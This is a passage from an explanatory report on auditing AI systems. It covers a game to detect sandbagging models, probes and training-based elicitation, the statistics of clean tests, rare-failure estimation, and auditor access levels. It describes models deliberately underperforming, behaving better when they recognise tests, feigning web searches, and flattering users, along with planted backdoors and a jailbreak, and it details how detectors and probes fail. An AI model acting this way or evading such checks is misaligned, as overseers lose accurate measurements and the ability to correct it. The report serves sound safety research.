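| Cedar | 70-billion-weight Llama that performed like a much smaller model on most tests | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | The same Llama, underperforming only on hacking | Yes | 93% | 49% |
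| Baobab | Model that overused double negatives | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Model that switched languages while reasoning | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Small model padded to look large | No | 95% | 95% |

The auditors got one model right in the first round and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. After the first round, they declared that Cedar was the only one of the five models anyone should deploy. The estimates probably exaggerate the auditors' confidence, since the rules rewarded extreme answers, but the direction of the errors is clear enough.

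A team of three had done better in an easier practice game, where they caught one of two sandbagging models and accused none of the harmless ones, which were released models that nobody had altered. Only one of the three also played in this game.

### What the auditors could see from outside

The auditors first read transcripts, with software to help them search. This had worked in the practice game, where one sandbagging model made mistakes that were hard to explain as honest errors, such as dropping the last row of a table. The auditors found nothing suspicious in Cedar's mistakes, which looked like those of any weak model.

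The auditors found many apparent signs of sandbagging in the harmless models. An automated analyst noticed that Baobab had scored 49.9% on the science questions and suggested that a score so close to half might be deliberate. The builders had made Yew from the trusted comparison model by adding layers that did nothing, so the two models gave exactly the same answers. But the extra layers made Yew look like a large model, so the auditors expected it to do better and mistook its failures for sandbagging.

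They also tried 16 additional prompts on each model. Some were encouraging, while others, such as a psalm, had nothing to do with the task. The auditors reasoned that a psalm shouldn't help a harmless model with physics, so any improvement would suggest sandbagging. But harmless models often improved with irrelevant prompts too. Yew and the trusted model both gained more from prompting than Cedar did. Prompting gave the auditors one success, when Oak's hacking score rose by 8 points and they correctly judged that it was probably sandbagging on that test, with 75% confidence. Taylor and colleagues later analysed all the results and found no significant difference between the gains on tests where a model was sandbagging and the gains on other tests.

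### What the activations revealed

White-box methods did somewhat better. The auditors told each model to play an honest or dishonest character making true or false statements, then trained a deception probe on the model's activations. The probe's scores were clearly raised on Cedar across many tests, and no other model showed this as consistently. The auditors had the right answer about Cedar in the first round but didn't trust the method enough to use it.

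The auditors had reasons for doubt. Baobab's double negatives triggered the probe, and they had no good way to correct for this. Maple also looked deceptive, but only because they had compared its scores with those from a small set of ordinary chats. When they used a larger and more varied set, Maple no longer looked deceptive.

The probe didn't work at all on Oak. The auditors discovered this when they told Oak to underperform and the probe's score did not rise as Oak's test results fell. This check takes little effort, and any auditor who plans to rely on such a probe should run it first.

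After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried methods that the auditors had not used. Probes trained specifically on sandbagging were about as useful as those for deception. Adding random noise to a model's weights can sometimes disrupt sandbagging. It raised the best score by an average of 9% on tests where a model was sandbagging, but also by 4% on the others, a difference too small to identify a sandbagging model reliably. In the eleven models that Le and colleagues studied, noise recovered at most 3% of the lost accuracy.

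Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features with written descriptions, revealed some features in Cedar about giving incorrect information. But they could also easily make a model look as if it was hiding capabilities when it wasn't. In the unaltered Llama, the most active feature during the tests was about refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't refused anything.

### What training revealed

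In the second round, the auditors looked for a question that a model kept getting wrong but Claude Opus, a stronger model, kept getting right. They trained the weaker model repeatedly on Claude's solution to that one question, then reran the whole test. The table includes their main results and some that Taylor and colleagues obtained after the game.

| Model and test | Before | After training on one solution | With password |
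|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning | 75% | 92% | 90% |
| Cedar, hacking | 31% | 59% | 58% |
| Cedar, science | 37% | 54% | 45% |
| Oak, hacking | 28% | 64% | 41% |
| Baobab (harmless), science | 55% | 65% | none |
| Trusted model, reasoning | 61% | 71% | none |
| Baobab (harmless), tic-tac-toe | 28% | 98% | none |

Training on a single solution raised both sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, to at least the level they reached with their passwords. This was enough for the auditors to identify Cedar as sandbagging. They missed Oak because they ran out of time before they could train any model on the hacking challenges, though the later training result would probably have persuaded them. They also had no time to train Yew, which improved only slightly when it was trained later. Seeing that would probably have made them less suspicious of it.

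More time would not have let the auditors show that Baobab wasn't hiding capabilities. Baobab's science score rose by 10 points, but so did the trusted model's reasoning score, so a gain of that size is normal for a model that isn't hiding anything. The auditors also kept whichever stage of training gave the best test score, which tends to inflate every gain a little.

The largest false alarm came from tic-tac-toe. The opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example. Baobab's 70-point gain was trivial new learning, but an auditor who looked only at its size would have called it sandbagging.

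Oak's result shows why the comparison with an unaltered model is useful. Training raised Oak's hacking score by 36 points, but the password raised it by only 13. Most of the other 23 points probably came from recovering an old skill that the builders had damaged by accident, rather than from new learning. The Llama model they made Oak from scored 57% on this test and reached 63% after the same training.

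Training on one test did not reliably help with another. Training on a science solution raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, but Oak, which underperformed only on hacking, did not improve at it after training on reasoning or programming. Training the models to stop refusing requests recovered no hidden ability and lowered most scores. An auditor therefore needs a correct example of the kind of task that causes concern.

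Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it. They recommend that developers investigate training models on the task before measuring a dangerous capability. This training may also improve a model that isn't sandbagging, which is fine if the aim is to find out how much the model can do. Detection is still worth pursuing, because a developer whose model is sandbagging needs to know that something went wrong in training.

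The results are not reliable estimates of how often real audits would succeed. The game had one team of auditors, and both sandbagging models came from the same Llama model. The builders trained them directly to underperform, so they had no need to reason about it in writing, where an auditor might have noticed. That may have made them harder to catch than a model that works out its own strategy. But password-locked models may also respond to training more easily than a model with its own reasons for holding back. Every test also had answers that a computer could check, while for an open-ended research task, nobody may be able to supply the correct solution that training requires.

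### Newer ways to detect sandbagging

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) looks for signs of sandbagging in multiple-choice answers, using an idea from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. A person who knows nothing will guess and get about a quarter of four-option questions right. Someone who does much worse must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. On 100 such questions, guessing gives a score of 12 or lower only about once in a thousand tests.

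Unlike the patients, the small models in the experiment favoured certain answer positions when told to underperform, rather than avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) proposes using this pattern as the warning sign. Llama-3-8B, told to underperform, chose option E or F in 58% of its answers. If an auditor shuffles the options and the model keeps choosing the same positions, it is not responding to their content. A confused model might do this too, so the auditor also needs to know how the model answers questions it has no reason to fail. A more capable model probably wouldn't leave such an obvious pattern.

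A more direct approach is to vary what the model would lose by doing well. *Propensities Please* (2026) observes that sandbagging is hard to detect because it means falling short of an ability that may be unknown. Its paired-input test therefore compares the model's own scores on data-analysis questions with and without a note saying that models which score too high will have some of their abilities removed. A lower score with the note is good evidence of sandbagging, as long as a harmless note of the same length doesn't also lower the score. Equal scores prove less, since the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

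White-box detectors still have trouble with unfamiliar kinds of sandbagging. The direction that Le and colleagues used to restore lost accuracy can also serve as a probe. In two small models, a probe fitted on school science questions caught every case of sandbagging on questions about hazardous knowledge, with a false-positive rate of 5%. But it failed when the researchers induced the sandbagging in a different way, for example by prompting instead of fine-tuning. It scored an average of 0.42 in such cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites similar evidence that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

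To fit such a probe, an auditor needs at least a few examples of the model answering honestly and a few of it holding back in the way the auditor wants to detect. Le and colleagues needed as few as two to five pairs, but they could produce these on demand with a password. They don't know whether naturally arising sandbagging would have the same simple structure in the activations.

Hidden capabilities may be hardest to detect when a model is doing work instead of taking a test, because nobody has a list of correct answers. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) is about models that hold back on this kind of task, such as reviewing code for security holes, where a person or a weaker model usually judges the result. If a model finds five holes and reports only the three easiest, a reviewer who could have found only two will think it did good work. An auditor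 can create some known answers by planting holes of varying difficulty in the code, then count how many the model reports.

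## What a clean audit proves and how long it stays valid

Auditors of commercial systems rarely know how many flaws there are to find, unlike an auditor who has planted security holes in code. Their best result is usually a long run of tests without a failure. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate consistent with that result.

### The arithmetic of clean tests

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time somebody uses it. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is

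(1 − p)ⁿ

After n clean tests, the auditor can ask how large p could be before such a run becomes implausible. The usual cut-off is 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n tests with no failures, the failure probability is at most about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If it were higher, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

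| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

Even a large audit of 10,000 clean tests can't rule out 3,000 failures a day in a product used ten million times a day. Lowering that limit to one a day would take 30 million clean tests. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests alone can't establish that.

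One failure among the n tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the grading software catches only half of all failures, a clean run supports a limit of 6/n. An auditor who asks an AI tutor 100 questions 100 times each gets 10,000 answers but tests only 100 situations. For failures that depend on the question, the limit is then closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that if all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50–50. The same is true of uses. If every probability of failure per use was equally likely beforehand, the chance of n more clean uses after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is just over a half. So 10,000 clean tests give roughly even odds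 that the next 10,000 uses will be clean, and a system used ten million times a day gets through those in less than a minute and a half.

### Two assumptions behind the limit

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both.

Making tests resemble real use is hard even for ordinary software. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers have to know how people will use the system, draw tests at random from that mix of uses, reproduce the real environment and recognise every failure correctly. They also have to show that the future will be like the past, with nothing building up inside the system over time. A school might manage this for a narrow tutoring assistant, but it is much harder for a general chatbot, whose users' questions change with the news and the school calendar. Some users also look for failures on purpose, and may find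 in an afternoon a failure that occurs on only one random question in a billion.

A model that sandbags, or that recognises tests and behaves better in them, breaks the assumption that it behaves the same in tests as in use. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because the model can pass all of them. The 3/n limit then applies only to the failure rate in tests, so the auditor has no limit for the failure rate in use.

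### Estimating failures too rare to see

A language model's answers vary randomly, so a question it refuses today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

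Another model judged the answers, and even rare mistakes by a judge add up over 10,000 attempts per request. If it wrongly flagged an average of one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the tested model never failed. The exact percentages may therefore be unreliable, but checking only one answer per question can clearly miss many failures.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every question is too expensive for routine use. Angell and colleagues reduced the number with importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events. They add a steering direction to the model's activations to make an unsafe version, which gives harmful answers much more often, and draw samples from that version instead. Each harmful answer then counts only in proportion to how likely the real model was to write it:

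estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here k is the number of samples, and h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise. The real model writes x with probability p(x), and the unsafe version with probability q(x). Suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers in 500 samples, and the real model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. The real model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000.

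The researchers could estimate probabilities of about that size with 500 samples, and they matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The auditor needs white-box access to steer the model. The main danger is that the unsafe version fails in different ways from the real one. If the real model can give a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never gives, the estimate will usually be too low, and the auditor will have no warning.

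*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities of much rarer events by adjusting the model's weights instead of its activations. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model keeps the ratios p(x)/q(x) stable. The paper tests the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities could be worked out separately, some as rare as one in a billion. For events that depended on particular words appearing and had probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. In 95% of repeated runs on GPT-2, its estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability on average. That is impressive for such rare events, but the largest model tested had 2.6 billion weights, and a word's appearance is much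 easier to define than manipulation.

Both methods estimate the risk of one fixed question, while a released product receives millions of different ones. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how bad the worst question would be in a much larger set than anybody had tested. They estimate the probability p that each test question produces the unwanted behaviour, then convert it to a score:

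ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory suggests that the highest score among n questions should rise roughly linearly with log n. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

Suppose, for example, that the worst of 100 questions elicits the behavior being tested for once in 100 million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The power of ten has halved, from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in questions, the worst of 10,000 will elicit the behavior once in 100 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 once in ten. An auditor who took one answer to each of the first 1,000 questions would almost certainly not have seen the behavior.

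Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, extrapolating from at most 1,000 questions to as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. When they extrapolated from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close. Some of the other errors must have been very large, because the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

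The researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any useful answer. They also drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source. Nobody checked the forecasts against billions of real questions, or against attackers who change their approach after a refusal.

### Replaying real conversations

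OpenAI has checked forecasts of a model's misbehaviour against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove that model's last answer and have the new model write one. The rate of misbehaviour that automated graders find in the new answers is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations to measure how far off the forecast was.

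OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations and covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. It also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts, on 13 cases where the real rate had changed by at least half. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in seven.

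For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that nothing would change from the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate than this simple forecast in eight of the 11 categories where behaviour did change. Its worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. Its forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers can fix, rather than to changes in what people asked.

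Replaying conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell a test from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, while it recognised traditional tests almost every time. Replaying is the best available answer to the worry that models behave differently when tested, at least for ordinary chat.

Simulating deployment with old conversations can't rule out very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a product with ten million messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 50 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Old conversations also can't show how people will use an ability that the old model didn't have.

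### Is a complete check impossible?

Because testing leaves so much room for failure, it would be better to prove that a system can never do something. A theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 seems to rule this out. It shows that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every computer program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

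No procedure can always tell whether a program will ever print a threat. If one could, we could take any program P that never prints threats and write a new program that runs P and then prints a threat. The new program would print a threat only if P finishes, so the procedure could tell whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

Rice's theorem concerns procedures that must work on every possible program, so it doesn't rule out checking the one network an auditor has. That network's fixed weights process a limited length of text in a fixed number of steps. The number of possible inputs is finite, so in principle the auditor could try them all. An agent that writes programs and saves files comes closer to the theorem's setting, but the auditor can still ask a bounded question, such as whether it deletes a certain file within its first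 1,000 steps. Running the agent answers that question for a given starting point.

The main obstacle is computing time. Yang and colleagues calculate that GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, has about 10⁴⁷ possible input sequences of just ten tokens. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 200 billion times the age of the universe. A mathematical proof can be faster because it can cover a whole range of inputs at once. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used this approach on networks of 300 neurons designed to prevent aircraft collisions. They also proved that the general problem for such networks is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

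A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. Engineers can write "never turn towards the other aircraft" as a formula, but nobody has done this for "never manipulate an anxious child". Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) observe in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that much safety research still relies on people recognising unsafe behaviour when they see it.

Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, gives a different argument for impossibility. He claims that nobody can monitor advanced AI systems well enough to predict some of their capabilities before they appear. Systems develop capabilities that no developer planned, such as GPT-4's ability to play chess, and people can test only for capabilities they have thought of. A system may also gain skills after testing, or behave well only until it has enough power to misbehave. Yampolskiy adds that thorough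 testing could eventually take much longer than training.

Part of Yampolskiy's claim is true only because of how he defines his terms. He defines monitorability as accurately predicting a system's potential advanced capabilities for any input, and he says that emergent properties cannot be detected in advance "by definition". Few complex machines would meet that standard. Auditors usually ask a narrower question, such as whether a model can break into a company's network, and Yampolskiy accepts that people may be able to predict specific capabilities.

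He has a stronger answer to critics who say that "emergent" abilities already exist in weaker form in smaller models. He replies that this may be true, but it doesn't help with abilities nobody tests for. Auditors should therefore list the capabilities they looked for, since a clean result covers no others. A broad search can sometimes find behaviour that nobody had listed. For example, OpenAI's automated audit of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before release. But that was one fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence that such searches would find a rare one.

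Yampolskiy also cites a cryptographic result that someone who trains a model can plant behaviour in it that outsiders have no practical way to detect, in some cases even with full access to the model. This is a good reason to examine who trained the model and how.

His article isn't entirely pessimistic. He passes on one suggestion to keep a full log of a system's history and be able to reproduce its earlier states exactly. Later auditors with better tools could then reopen a clean audit and look for the point at which the system began to hide something.

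### Assurance cases

Aircraft makers face the same statistical problem as AI auditors, yet they build safe planes. A catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that showing this by testing alone would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running continuously.

The makers therefore begin with the design. They list what could go wrong, remove or contain each hazard, and check that the finished system matches the plan. Suppose this leaves them 95% confident that the system has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby say that n clean hours then make another 10n clean hours likely, whereas without that confidence, n clean hours give only even odds of another n. Most of the assurance comes from understanding the design, because makers with that much confidence already expect the system to run cleanly.

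Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can yet understand AI systems well enough for this, so they prefer to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that engineers can check thoroughly. A conventional program could, for instance, block any payment above a fixed amount, whatever the AI proposed. This works well when the dangerous action is easy to define, but it is less useful for an AI tutor, which acts only through words.

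Researchers use probes, decoders and searches for hidden objectives to try to gain some of the missing understanding. None of the error rates measured so far would justify 95% confidence that a model is free of faults, but several partial methods might support a weaker claim if someone explains how they fit together.

An assurance case uses a structured argument to connect a specific claim about the system to evidence from observations, measurements and experiments. The argument breaks the main claim into smaller ones until the evidence supports each of them directly. Bloomfield and Rushby also want people to challenge the case and look for doubts that could defeat it.

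Suppose a developer claims that "this model lacks capability X", where X is breaking into a typical company's network without expert help. The claim needs more detail before anyone can test it, such as which version of the model, which tools it has, and how much money and time the user can spend. The case might then look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A model that can do X would succeed at these test tasks | Specialists review the tasks | There may be a way to do X that the tasks don't cover |
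| The model fails the tasks | Scores from many attempts at each task | The marking may overlook partial success |
| It fails because it lacks the ability | Best scores after better prompts, tools and fine-tuning | Stronger elicitation may exist, or the model may be sandbagging |
| People will use the same system that the auditor tested | Records of the weights, tools and settings | The developer or a user may add something |

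The weakest step is concluding that a model can't do a task because it failed when tested. Evidence for the other steps can be direct, since specialists can examine the tasks and anyone with access to two sets of weights can compare them. But an auditor can't try every way of eliciting a capability, and GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores show how much an untried set-up can matter.

Suppose the auditor is 95% sure of each of the other three steps but only 70% sure of this one. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the whole claim is

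0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 60%

Removing every doubt about the other steps would raise the result only to 70%. The auditor should therefore spend any extra time on elicitation.

A clean result is also stronger if the model fails by a wide margin. If a fine-tuned model with good tools still can't do tasks far easier than X, an undiscovered trick would have to improve it enormously to make the claim false. But if it just misses the pass mark on tasks as hard as X, a slightly better prompt might be enough. So a report that a model "failed the test" can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how far short the model fell.

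### When a finding expires

The claim that people will use the same system that was tested is often the first to fail, because developers keep changing their products. A skill that was harmless in conversation can do damage once the system has a new tool. A system that keeps learning can also change even if its developer does nothing, like the coding agent that refused far fewer harmful requests once it had its own notes to read.

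An accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends that auditors attach validity conditions to each finding, such as the model version, the safety settings and how people access the system. Auditors would also state in advance which changes matter. If one of those changes occurs, the finding would automatically lose its status or drop to a lower level until someone reviews it. Alternatively, auditors could give the finding an expiry date.

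For Ana's tutor, a finding might read: "We found no increase in false praise for pupils who seem anxious. This applies to version 3 of the model, without web access, for pupils aged 11 to 14, with memory cleared each term, until 30 June." If the company gives the tutor web access in March, the finding lapses. The company then has to show why it should be renewed, and the school doesn't have to work out whether it still holds.

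Brundage and colleagues propose checking different things at different intervals. An auditor might review a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, look at a model again after new training or a serious incident, and use software to monitor its behaviour continuously. They mention precedents in other industries, such as aviation, where a company has to apply to amend its certificate if changes in its activities mean it no longer meets the requirements.

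AI developers update their products much more often than aircraft makers do, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new review. With a fixed threshold, small updates can also add up to a large change that no one reviews. For example, if a review is due when an update raises the rate of flattery by 5%, ten updates in a row that each raise it by 4% would raise it by 48% in total without triggering one. The developer should therefore compare each version with the one the auditor examined, as well as with the version just before it.

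Vadlamani and colleagues propose that auditors treat the whole problem as one of continuous statistical monitoring. Software would estimate the risk that a system in use is violating a stated limit, allowing for noisy data and for correct answers that arrive late or never. Their paper doesn't test a complete monitoring system. False alarms are one practical difficulty. If a monitor runs a separate test at the usual 5% level every week, a system that never changes has a 93% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change, so the developer has to decide how to balance the two before monitoring begins.

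A monitor also needs an agreed definition of failure. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positives, and the developer replied that the scores met a different standard of fairness. A later auditing tool supported both claims. If an auditor had written only that a finding would lapse when the system became "unfair", the two sides could have argued indefinitely over whether the finding still held.

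### Changes approved in advance

A system that learns from use would soon lose its approval if every update voided every finding, so regulators have begun approving some changes in advance.

In the United States, a company that makes medical software can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the product. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such plans, and the agency issued its final guidance for AI software two years later. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make and how it will develop, test and release them, and it assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

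Suppose a company makes a program that looks for lung tumours in scans. The plan might allow the company to retrain the program every three months on scans from new hospitals. The plan would specify where those scans come from, which separate set the company uses for testing, and the minimum share of tumours the retrained program must find. If a new version misses that minimum, the company can't release it under the plan. To make the program look for heart disease as well, the company would generally need to go back to the FDA.

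Such a plan suits a product with one job and a clear measure of success. Writing one for a general chatbot would be much harder, because its developer can't list all the ways an update may change it. A plan based on the tests OpenAI ran in April 2025 would have allowed the GPT-4o update that led the model to flatter users.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, a category that includes many systems for judging creditworthiness or evaluating what pupils have learned. A developer must assess whether such a system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. It must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that alters the system's intended purpose, or one that affects compliance and was not planned for in the original assessment.

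If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the developer determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. The developer must also limit feedback loops, in which the system's biased outputs influence what it learns next, and monitor the system while it is in use.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for systems with uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including education and credit. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

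Suppose the developer of Ana's tutor records in advance that the tutor will learn to adjust the difficulty of its problems to each pupil's results. Once the rules apply, the tutor can keep learning this without a new assessment. If it also learns that flattery keeps anxious pupils online, that change is outside the plan, and the developer would have to assess the tutor again if the change affected its compliance. But someone would have to notice the flattery first, and a monitor that tracked only difficulty and test scores would miss it.

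## Who does the checking

A developer will notice that its AI tutor has begun to flatter pupils only if somebody measures flattery. The engineers who trained the tutor are best placed to do this, because they know they rewarded it for long sessions. But they also have a release date to meet, and some may own shares in the company. An outside auditor has less to lose from a bad result but usually knows much less about the system.

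### What each group can see and stop

| | Can see | Can decide | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development team | Data, weights, activations and logs | How to train the system and what to fix | Its own training runs, and a release if managers agree |
| Internal audit | Most of the same material, on request | What to examine and report to managers | Whatever managers have authorised it to stop |
| Outside auditor | What its agreement with the company allows | Its own conclusions, and sometimes what to publish | Usually nothing |
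| Government | What the law lets it demand or the company volunteers | Whether the company has broken the law | A release, where the law gives it that power |

Developers do most of the testing themselves. They fix the problems they find and test again before deciding whether to release a model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that outsiders add specialist knowledge and think of tests the developers haven't tried.

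Internal auditors work for the company that builds the AI system, but outside its product teams. They can take a complaint to senior managers or the board, but those people also decide what to do about it. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance.

Outside auditors mostly rely on persuasion and publicity. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI systems automating research. It then published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

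Even a government body may lack the power to check a company's claims fully. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of getting around the safeguards on any request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute couldn't properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word.

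It also matters who chooses what to examine. A large developer has research models, previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than its public product. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly finds that the main product is well controlled but misses a riskier system elsewhere in the company. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses its models internally.

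### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The levels don't measure how safe a company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
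|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks, with queries to several versions of one system and some internal documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with deeper access to systems, internal records and staff | That the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, and that the samples are typical | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
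| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with surprise inspections and records that reveal tampering | Nothing about the company's honesty, though unknown flaws in the auditors' tools could still defeat them | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose the company behind Ana's tutor claims it never rewarded long sessions. At AAL-1, the auditor would largely accept this and test whether the tutor flatters pupils. At AAL-2, the auditor would read a sample of the training records and interview the engineers, but a company that hid one training run could still pass. An AAL-3 auditor would probably find a large hidden run. An AAL-4 auditor would assume the company might have forged its records and look for evidence of that.

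Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

One difficulty is showing that a company has disclosed all its work. Auditors would need compute accounting, which means tracking what the company's chips have run and comparing it with the disclosed work. If the disclosed work accounts for only 70% of the computing power used, the other 30% might be customer traffic, failed experiments or a secret training run. At AAL-4, auditors would also need chips that can produce proof of what they ran, and a way to check that nobody has tampered with them.

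Safe ways of giving outsiders deep access are immature too. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Qualified auditors are also scarce, and AAL-3 would occupy several teams for years. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they called both dates uncertain and conditional on large investments starting soon.

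### The case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests are losing their value because models increasingly recognise them. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of the o3 model. Removing passages about possibly being in a test raised the model's rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. These effects are larger than those reported for the open-weight models mentioned earlier. An auditor who can only send messages to a model can't run this experiment.

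Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough either. In 0.8% of cases, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, mentioned being tested, but Anthropic's white-box tools detected unspoken awareness of testing in 6.5%.

Apollo Research wants evaluators to have a model's unedited reasoning, its activations, permission to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants outside evaluators to be able to use any method the developer has for making the model less aware that it is being tested. Under its proposed parity rule, outside evaluators would get whatever access the developer's own evaluators used, or an equivalent, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it. The rule is practical because nobody has to predict which tools will matter next year.

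Apollo Research evaluates models, so it would benefit from these changes, but its experiments support the argument. Even white-box access doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In the sandbagging game described earlier, the auditors had all the weights and activations and still misjudged most of the models.

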